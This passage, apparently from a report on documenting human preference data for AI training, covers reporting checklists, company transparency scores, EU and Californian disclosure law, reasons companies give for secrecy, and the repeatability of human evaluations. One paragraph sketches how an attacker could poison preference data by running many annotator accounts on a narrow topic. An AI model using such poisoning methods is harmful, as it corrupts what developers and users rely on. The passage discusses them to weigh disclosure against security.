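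Suppose the average paper reports 40%, 44%, 48% and 52% of the applicable details in the four years before a checklist is introduced, and 57%, 58%, 59% and 60% in the four years after. If the earlier trend had continued, the figure would have been 56% in the fifth year and 68% in the eighth. Reporting is therefore one percentage point above the trend in the fifth year and eight points below it in the eighth, even though the average for the four years after the checklist is 12.5 points higher than the average for the four years before.

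The real results followed a similar pattern. Completeness rose steadily until 2021, was slightly above the trend in 2022, and then rose more slowly. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that the checklist caused a substantial immediate improvement.

They offer several explanations. The checklist may have made official what many authors already did, especially since it was based on one that NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, had introduced in 2021. Authors could have started changing their habits before 2022, which would make the earlier trend steeper and the checklist's effect look smaller. An average could also hide improvements in one kind of study and declines in another.

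A change in the mix of papers is a less likely explanation. Evaluations of model output, which tend to report less than new datasets, became much more common after 2022 and could have lowered the average, but progress slowed at about the same time in both kinds of study. The researchers also suggest that the checklist may have made reporting more uniform, because the three largest conferences ended up at similar levels. This is weak evidence, since two of them had been catching up with the third before the checklist existed.

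The extended trend is an unreliable benchmark because it rests on only four years of data, and completeness can't keep rising at the same rate forever. If progress would have slowed anyway, the comparison could hide a real benefit from the checklist. The study of the *Nature* journals had other journals for comparison, but this analysis had no venues without a checklist. Conferences adopted their checklists at different times, so comparing early and late adopters might give a better answer. For now, the result suggests that a large, sudden benefit is unlikely but a modest one is still possible, which is consistent with the medical trials in which nobody followed up on the checklists.

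The audit suggests that language models could make follow-up checks cheaper. Extracting the data with a model cost about €8,300 for 1,995 candidate papers, or roughly €4 each, while coding the 41 papers in the test set by hand cost about €150 each. A conference could afford to run a model on every submission. Because the model made mistakes about recruitment, having it flag possible omissions for a person to confirm would be safer than letting it reject papers.

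### Little evidence about preference data

Only 353 of the 2,667 tasks (13%) asked annotators to compare or rank items, and many such tasks test a finished model and produce no training data. The published rates combine comparison and ranking tasks with others, such as marking names in a text, so they can't be used as estimates for preference datasets. Kunilovskaya and colleagues have released their data, so others could analyze the 353 tasks separately, with a margin of error of about five points for a figure near 50%. They would first have to separate the comparisons used for training from those used for evaluation.

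Both audits left out several details that matter for comparisons. A paper could get full marks in both without stating whether annotators could declare a tie, whether the software randomized the order of the answers, or which models generated them. It could also omit whether annotators applied the developer's rules or gave their own opinions.

The audits cover NLP venues, but companies collect much of their preference data for models they describe elsewhere or not at all. Even within those venues, the larger audit's search terms probably favored papers with better reporting. The audit compared its papers with a random sample and found differences in both directions, the largest being 16 and 18 percentage points. It also warns that leaving a step out of a paper doesn't prove the researchers skipped it. They may have trained their annotators carefully and cut the description to save space.

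### What companies disclose

The broadest comparison of companies comes from Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, who scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. A company gets one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators. Three of these concern data that people create for training:

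- the five largest sources of new human-generated data
- the instructions given to the people who produced it
- how those people are paid, where they are located and what labor protections they have

The published breakdown by topic gives each company a combined score for these three indicators and nine others on how companies acquire data, such as by web crawling and licensing. IBM met all 12, so it met all three, while OpenAI met one of the 12, so it met at most one of the three.

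| Company | Data acquisition (out of 12) | Human-generated data (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12 | 3 |
| AI21 Labs | 11 | 2 or 3 |
| Writer | 7 | 0 to 3 |
| Google | 4 | 0 to 3 |
| Meta | 4 | 0 to 2 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 0 to 3 |
| Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek | 2 each | 0 to 2 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0 | 0 |

Meta's limit is lower than Google's because, according to Wan and colleagues, Meta stopped disclosing its instructions for creating data. At least eight of the 13 companies therefore missed one or more of the three indicators.

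A company can get a full score while disclosing little about its preference data. "Human-generated data" also covers example answers that people write from scratch, and companies rank their sources by volume. A long written answer takes up far more space than a click on the better of two, so a company could list its five largest sources and leave out its comparisons. The index also generally gives a point to a company that clearly explains that a contract prevents it from disclosing something, even though readers still don't get the information.

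The average total score was 40.69 out of 100, which appears as 41 on the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and as 40 in the paper's abstract. The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Much of the drop since 2024 could come from changes in the test, since the researchers made several indicators stricter and kept only nine unchanged. They also scored four companies for the first time, and all four were below the average.

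But some companies disclosed less than before. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and fewer companies cooperated with the index. The share of contacted companies that prepared a report on their own practices fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Companies that prepared one scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers had to assemble from public sources. One reason is that companies can use their reports to publish facts that outsiders couldn't have found. Preparing a report doesn't fully explain the scores, though, because OpenAI did so and still met only one of the 12 indicators on acquiring data.

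A company's score can also be a poor guide to how well it documents a particular dataset. NVIDIA declined to take part in the index, yet its HelpSteer3 dataset is unusually well documented. A company has a reason to explain a dataset it releases for others to use, but may have no such reason to explain the data behind a commercial model, which outsiders see only through the model's answers.

### What the law requires

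Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. According to Wan and colleagues, the obligations took effect in August 2025, with penalties from August 2, 2026. The official template sorts data by source, such as public datasets, web pages, user data and synthetic data. A developer can describe where its text came from without explaining who compared answers to produce the preference data, or what those people were asked.

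The Act also requires technical documentation for regulators. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they will comply, includes a form for this documentation. The field most relevant to preference data covers how the developer obtained and selected its data, including the methods and resources it used for annotation. A developer could fill it in with nearly everything in a good account of preference data or with one sentence about "trained contractors", because the form doesn't break annotation down into recruitment, instructions, pay and disagreement.

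The public may never see the answer, because the code only encourages companies to consider publishing what they document. Mistral had signed the code by the time of the index but met none of the 12 public indicators on acquiring data. This shows the difference between the two kinds of disclosure, but the code was only a few months old then, so it isn't evidence that the law has failed.

California's training-data transparency act, Assembly Bill 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, starting in January 2026. For labeled data, the summary must describe the types of labels, a requirement that the phrase "human preference labels" would seem to satisfy. Developers must also say whether they used synthetic data. Readers might learn from this that some labels were machine-made, but not what share.

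The developer in the earlier invented example, which removed 3,000 of its 20,000 judgments because annotators disagreed, could probably meet all these duties without telling the public about the removal. The laws serve other purposes, such as helping copyright holders find out whether a developer used their work, and a list of sources is more useful for that than for interpreting a preference.

### The case for withholding information

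Anthropic told the index's researchers that 27 of the 100 items were proprietary and that it kept them private to protect its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Amazon acknowledged not disclosing 33 items, and Google acknowledged not disclosing 30. Google sometimes gave more specific reasons, including trade secrets and the risk that someone could tamper with its training data.

#### Trade secrets

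A competitor that obtained a company's detailed annotation guidelines could hire annotators to follow them and imitate a product's personality without paying for the trial and error behind it. The mix of prompts may also reveal an unannounced product.

Google argues that details about computing power, model size and training data can be revealing in combination, even if each is harmless alone. The same argument applies to annotation. If a company publishes the number of comparisons, the median time per comparison and the hourly pay, anyone can estimate its labor costs. For example, 500,000 comparisons at six minutes each and $30 an hour would cost $1.5 million. A breakdown by subject would also show where the company is investing.

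The trade secrecy argument is much weaker for other details. Knowing the agreement rate, the share of judgments removed or the rule for ties would do little to help a competitor copy a product. A company can also report pay by country without revealing its budget if it gives the number of comparisons only as a range. Trade secrecy therefore can't justify withholding every detail about annotation.

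IBM's perfect score on data acquisition shows that a commercial developer can disclose this kind of information and stay in business, though disclosure might harm OpenAI or Google more. Wan and colleagues found that the three most transparent companies all sell mainly to other businesses, and suggest that such customers want to know more because they take on some of the model's risks. Openness may therefore bring IBM sales that it wouldn't bring a company with mostly individual users. Still, the large differences between companies suggest that secrecy is partly a choice, not just a requirement for competing in this market.

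#### Security and gaming

The tampering that concerns Google is called data poisoning. Someone who knows where a company gets its data can plant misleading examples there. For preference data, an attacker could register as an annotator with the company's vendor and always favor a certain kind of answer.

As with chatbot use, the damage an attacker can do depends on how the annotation work is divided. An attacker with ten accounts among 1,000 equally busy annotators can barely change the overall result. But if only 20 accounts judge questions about elections and the attacker runs ten of them, the attacker controls half of those labels. A company could reasonably keep secret which vendor handles a sensitive subject and still report the type of vendor and the number of annotators.

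This kind of compromise has a precedent. Eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their models from theft in enough detail to earn a point. Wan and colleagues think companies can disclose this much with little or no loss of security.

Companies could also worry that others will exploit published criteria. If annotators in a public contest between models must reward answers with sources, a developer can train its model to add sources whether or not they support the answer. Publishing the criteria after the contest avoids most of this problem. The worry is a poor reason to withhold criteria for finished training data, since competitors can't change judgments that annotators have already made.

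#### Vendor contracts

Under the index, a company that says it can't get information from a vendor, or has already promised to keep it confidential, receives the same point as a company that publishes the details. This is fair to companies in that position, but over time it could reward companies for signing restrictive contracts. A separate category, "withheld under contract", would give companies credit for honesty without treating the two responses as equally informative.

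#### Confidential audits

A company that can't publish its records could show them to an independent auditor. Suppose it announces that annotators preferred its new model 55% of the time but keeps the judgments private. The auditor could read the guidelines, restore any judgments the company excluded and recalculate the result. If the share falls to 49%, the auditor could report that the model's lead depends on the exclusions, without publishing the prompts or naming the vendor. An auditor could also confirm that annotators in each country earned more than a living wage, without disclosing their pay rates.

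Giving an outside party direct access to the training data answers the objection about trade secrets better than publishing a summary vague enough to reveal none. Few companies seem prepared to do so. At least eight of the 13 companies in the index did not meet its indicator for such access.

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can also limit the questions the auditor asks, so the audit report would have to state who set the questions and which records the auditor saw. Auditors can't anticipate every later use of the data, such as training an automated judge. A confidential audit can support a company's claim about its own model, but people who reuse a released dataset need the documentation themselves.

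## Whether fuller reporting makes results easier to repeat

People who recommend reporting guidelines usually expect them to lead to fuller papers, which then allow other researchers to repeat the work and get the same result. The trials of checklists, templates and expert checks tested only whether papers became fuller. A very full paper can still omit a crucial detail, and even a perfect description doesn't guarantee a matching result. Suppose 55% of a population prefers model A's answers to model B's, and a researcher asks 100 randomly chosen people for one comparison each. A second researcher who copies every detail will still fail to find a majority for A about 18% of the time, by chance.

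### Few studies measure repetition directly

*Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research* (Dudda, Kormann and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 105 studies of attempts to make research easier to repeat, found in a search that ended in August 2023. Only 15 directly measured reproducibility, replicability or a closely related outcome, such as errors in the published statistics. The others measured something that ought to help, such as data sharing or completeness of reporting.

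| What the 15 studies tested | Number |
|---|---|
| Journal policies on sharing data or code | 3 |
| Whether data sharing reduces statistical inconsistencies | 3 |
| Badges for papers with open data | 2 |
| Software tools | 2 |
| Standard procedures across laboratories | 2 |
| Registered reports, which journals accept before the results exist | 1 |
| A training community for researchers | 1 |
| A statistical correction for false positives | 1 |

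None of the 15 studies tested a reporting guideline. Most checked whether reanalyzing the same data gave the published result. For preference data, this is less relevant than replicability, since even an undocumented dataset can pass such a test. Dudda and colleagues classify only the two studies of laboratory procedures as tests of replicability.

The review lists five randomized studies in a table and six in its text, and all measured indirect outcomes. Four of the six are the trials of COBWEB, WebCONSORT, reminders to reviewers and expert checks at *BMJ Open*. The best-designed studies therefore assessed only the finished paper.

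Dudda and colleagues conclude that the evidence "remains remarkably limited" and that the direct studies had mixed results. In 60 of the 105 studies, the original researchers judged the intervention favorably, but Dudda and colleagues warn that selective publication or optimism could explain some of this. They also argue that the effects of these interventions should be measured, even if transparency is good practice in itself, because the interventions take up researchers' and editors' time.

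Without direct evidence, repeatability can be estimated from the papers themselves, but the estimate may reflect problems other than reporting. Williams, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Weaknesses in Experimental Design and Reporting Decrease the Likelihood of Reproducibility*, concluded that many cardiovascular studies were unlikely to be reproducible, but they didn't repeat any. They scored papers against the ARRIVE guidelines and calculated statistical power, the chance that an experiment detects a real effect. For a 20% change, typical power was 0.27, so a typical experiment would miss a real change of that size 73% of the time. Such low power is a good reason to expect failed repeats, but fuller reporting would not raise it.

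### What missing details prevent

There is better evidence that incomplete descriptions stop people from repeating work. *Poor description of non-pharmacological interventions* examined 137 non-drug treatments from trials that six leading medical journals published in 2009. Two raters checked each paper, and any appendices or websites, for eight details and found that 53 treatments (39%) were adequately described. Emailing the authors completed only a third of the inadequate descriptions, which raised the total to 81 (59%).

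*Better reporting of interventions* (Hoffmann, Glasziou and colleagues, 2014) introduced TIDieR, a checklist for this problem. Its items include what materials and procedures the researchers used, who delivered the treatment, and how often.

Reporting can improve without making a treatment easier to repeat. *Description of complex interventions* found that descriptions of complex treatments other than drugs had not improved since 2002. Yet it cites a study of 20,920 trials, which found that authors had become better at reporting how they assigned patients to groups. That information helps readers judge a trial but not deliver the treatment. Both studies of TIDieR's effect in the review by Dudda and colleagues assessed how fully papers described treatments, not whether anyone could carry them out.

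#### The cancer biology project

The most detailed account of attempts to repeat published experiments comes from cancer research. In *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. They could not write a complete protocol for any of them from the paper alone. They needed a few clarifications for 17 experiments, some for 77, moderate clarifications for 60, and strong or extreme ones for 39. One of the worst-described experiments involved injecting mice with tumor cells, but the paper left out how many cells the researchers injected and exactly which days they took measurements.

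The original authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of experiments, but for 32% they were no help at all or didn't reply. The data needed to calculate the size of the original effect were public for only four experiments, and the team could not obtain any data for 68%. The team completed 50 experiments from 23 papers.

The team faced other obstacles besides missing details. It published very detailed, peer-reviewed protocols for 87 experiments from 29 papers, but 67% of the protocols still needed changes once laboratory work began, and the team could make only 41% of those changes. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* describes the 11 papers for which the team never finished the planned work, partly because of ordinary technical problems.

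In *What have we learned?*, an editorial in the journal that published the project, Rodgers and Collings (2021) conclude that this kind of research is less reproducible than it should be. But the project can't show whether fully described experiments give more repeatable results, because none of the experiments it examined was fully described.

Machine learning researchers can describe a computation exactly by publishing their code. *ReproBridge* (2026) covers 36 papers from the ICML 2026 conference, all with usable public code, and reports compatible numbers for 70.3% of 1,463 results. For the rest, the numbers disagreed or there were problems such as code that would not run. Preference data are harder to repeat in one respect, because they come from human annotators, who can't be shared like code.

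### Trying to repeat human evaluations

The closest evidence on annotation comes from ReproHum, a project on what makes human evaluations of language systems repeatable. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, searched two leading NLP venues and found 177 papers from 2018 to 2022. They kept 116 after removing papers without a suitable evaluation and those whose evaluations would cost more than about $2,000 to repeat or needed specialists such as doctors.

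| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Suitable for repeating | 116 |
| Enough public information to repeat | Fewer than 6 |
| Author replied to emails | 45 |
| Author supplied enough information to continue | 20 |
| All the required details clear for at least one experiment | 15 |

Authors who could not help most often said that they had left their positions, usually as graduate students, and had not kept the files. Some researchers at companies could not share information for business reasons. Developers therefore need to write documentation while the project is running rather than promise to answer questions later.

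A companion paper by Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, checked the estimate on 20 randomly chosen papers and again found enough information in 5%, or one paper. By itself, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 25%. The sample is more informative about which details were missing. Of its 26 experiments, all had a clearly identified dataset, 14 had a clear number of participants, and only three had clear information about the instructions participants received.

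These figures are much lower than the rates in the audits of NLP papers because repeating a study requires all the important details. If a study needs five details to be repeatable and each appears independently in 40% of papers, only 1% of papers contain all five. Raising each rate to 60% increases average completeness by 20 percentage points, but 92% of papers still lack at least one detail. A guideline could therefore improve completeness considerably but make few additional studies repeatable.

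ReproHum also found mistakes that nobody had noticed. Its researchers selected six experiments to repeat and at first found problems in five. Thomson, Reiter and Belz later reported in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* that every experiment they had selected had flaws. Some of the original researchers had loaded the wrong systems' outputs, excluded participants without a fixed rule or published incorrect numbers. A checklist can prompt authors to state their exclusion rules, but it can't make them report a mistake they don't know about. Releasing the files that annotators saw gives others a chance to find such mistakes.

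### How the repeated results compared

ReproHum's partner laboratories later repeated individual experiments, using detailed information from the original authors. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight repeats of six experiments. In each experiment, people judged the output of two or more systems.

| What people judged | Format | Pairs of systems in the same order |
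|---|---|---|
| Readability of questions for children | Rating from 1 to 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Factual errors in scientific definitions | Yes or no | 1 of 3 |
| Informativeness of summaries | Best and worst of four | 6 of 6 |
| Whether rewriting preserved the meaning | Rating from 0 to 100 | 6 of 15 |
| Overall quality of summaries | Ranking of two | 1 of 1 in one repeat, 0 of 1 in the other |
| Closeness of paraphrases to the original | Choice between two | 6 of 6 in both repeats |

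The original and repeat scores differed most in the experiment on scientific definitions. When both evaluators had to agree that a definition contained an error, the original study found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' definitions. The repeat found 57%, 51% and 54%. Each study had only two evaluators, so one unusually strict person could have caused the difference. The organizers also gave the task to language models, whose results matched the original ranking. This makes the original ranking more plausible, but it doesn't explain why the new evaluators judged the definitions differently.

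Whether a repeat succeeded can depend on the measure. In the readability experiment, the new evaluators scored every system 0.6 to 0.9 points lower but ranked the systems in the same order. A developer who wants to choose the best system would call this a success, but one who requires an average score of at least 4 would not.

The organizers also compared 26 experiments from 2023 to 2025 using the coefficient of variation, roughly the spread of the scores as a percentage of their average. By their approximate thresholds, eight experiments repeated well, 13 moderately and five poorly. Relative judgments, such as preferences, had a lower average variation than direct ratings (16% compared with 23%), but a few direct-rating experiments that repeated very poorly account for the difference. The medians are 20% for relative judgments and 18% for direct ratings. The number of evaluators seems to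 matter more than the type of judgment. Of the 14 experiments with at least seven evaluators, 13 had a variation below 23%.

Two other repeats used tasks closer to the choices in a preference dataset. One, which the companion paper by Belz and colleagues covers, asked people to rate how strongly they preferred one text to another, from −3 to 3. The ranking stayed the same among fluent speakers but reversed among native speakers. The repeat had only 11 participants, so this difference may be due to chance, but nobody could have noticed it without a record of the participants' language backgrounds.

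The other, *ReproHum #0927-03* by Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, could not reproduce an evaluation of how fluently language models continue a text. Its participants were more inclined to prefer one of the systems' responses. The researchers had limited information about the original study and no access to its participants or their individual answers. The new participants may have had different tastes or understood the task differently.

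ReproHum can't show whether better reporting leads to more consistent results, because it has no comparison group. Its laboratories worked from information that the original authors supplied, and nobody repeated the same experiments using only the published papers. The experiments also evaluated finished systems rather than collecting preference data for training.

### What a different result can mean

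Fuller reporting may make a second team's results more likely to match the first's by helping it collect preference data in the same way. It can also help readers identify why results differ, which would be useful even if results matched no more often.

In the earlier dataset 2, 60% of labels come from a group that chooses answer A 90% of the time, and the rest come from a group that chooses it 40% of the time. The overall share for A is 70%. A second team in another country asks the same question but gets only 20% of its labels from the first group, so its share for A is 50%. If neither team records group membership, the second team seems to have failed to reproduce the result. If both do, readers can see that each group answered as before. Weighting the second team's groups to match the first team's mix brings the share back to 70%.

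A dataset about values can therefore be accurate even if another pool of people would give a different result. In this example, it would be suspicious if the second pool also chose A 70% of the time overall, because its members may have been guessing what the developer wanted or picking the longer answer instead of giving their own opinions.

When annotators apply a company's style rule, a new pool with the same training should give nearly the same labels. A large difference suggests that the rule is unclear or that the first team didn't report all of its coaching. For questions of fact, a difference means that at least one pool made mistakes.

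Fuller reporting also makes it easier to explain away a failed replication. Two teams that each report 30 details will probably differ on several of them, and the original team can blame whichever difference is most convenient. The explanation is more convincing if somebody predicted the effect of that difference before seeing the new result, or if a further experiment tests it by changing only that detail.

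### An experiment for preference data

Comparing well-documented datasets with badly documented ones would not settle whether documentation helps, because careful teams probably write fuller papers and also collect better data. A fairer test would give different teams different descriptions of the same project. It could work as follows:

1. Fourteen teams each collect three judgments on 300 pairs of answers from two models. Some projects ask annotators to apply a style rule, some ask about facts, and some ask for personal opinions.
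2. Each team writes two descriptions of its project, one typical of current papers and one that covers every item in a proposed standard.
3. Four new teams repeat each project with the same prompts and answers. The organizers randomly give two of them the ordinary description and two the full one. The new teams can't contact the original team.
4. Each original team also repeats its own project with new annotators from the same source. This shows how closely the results can match when the team knows everything about the project.
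5. Before anyone sees the new results, independent assessors read the description that each new team received and an account of what the team did. They predict whether the new result will differ from the original, and in which direction.

The main outcome would be the gap between the share preferring the first model in the original project and the share in the repeat. For the opinion projects, the researchers would calculate this gap before and after adjusting for differences between the pools. The assessors' predictions would show whether full descriptions make differences easier to explain, even if the differences are no smaller.

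The number of teams matters more than the number of comparisons. The design has 28 teams in each group. That gives the study about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the groups if the average gap is eight percentage points with the ordinary description and five with the full one, gaps vary between teams with a standard deviation of four points, and the teams' results are independent. Including the original projects and the teams' own repeats, the study requires 84 rounds of collection with 900 judgments each. At $1 per judgment, the annotators would cost $75,600, about 15% of the $500,000 contract that Lambert describes as smallish. The study would probably also have to pay for the researchers' time, since nobody outside ReproHum submitted a repeat to the shared task in 2025.

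If the original teams can repeat their own results but new teams with the full description can't, the standard is missing something important. If the original teams can't either, documentation isn't the main problem, and the projects may need more annotators or a clearer question. The researchers could also remove one randomly chosen section, such as training or pay, from each full description to learn which sections matter. With 28 teams and six sections, only about five teams would lack each section, so only very large effects would show up.
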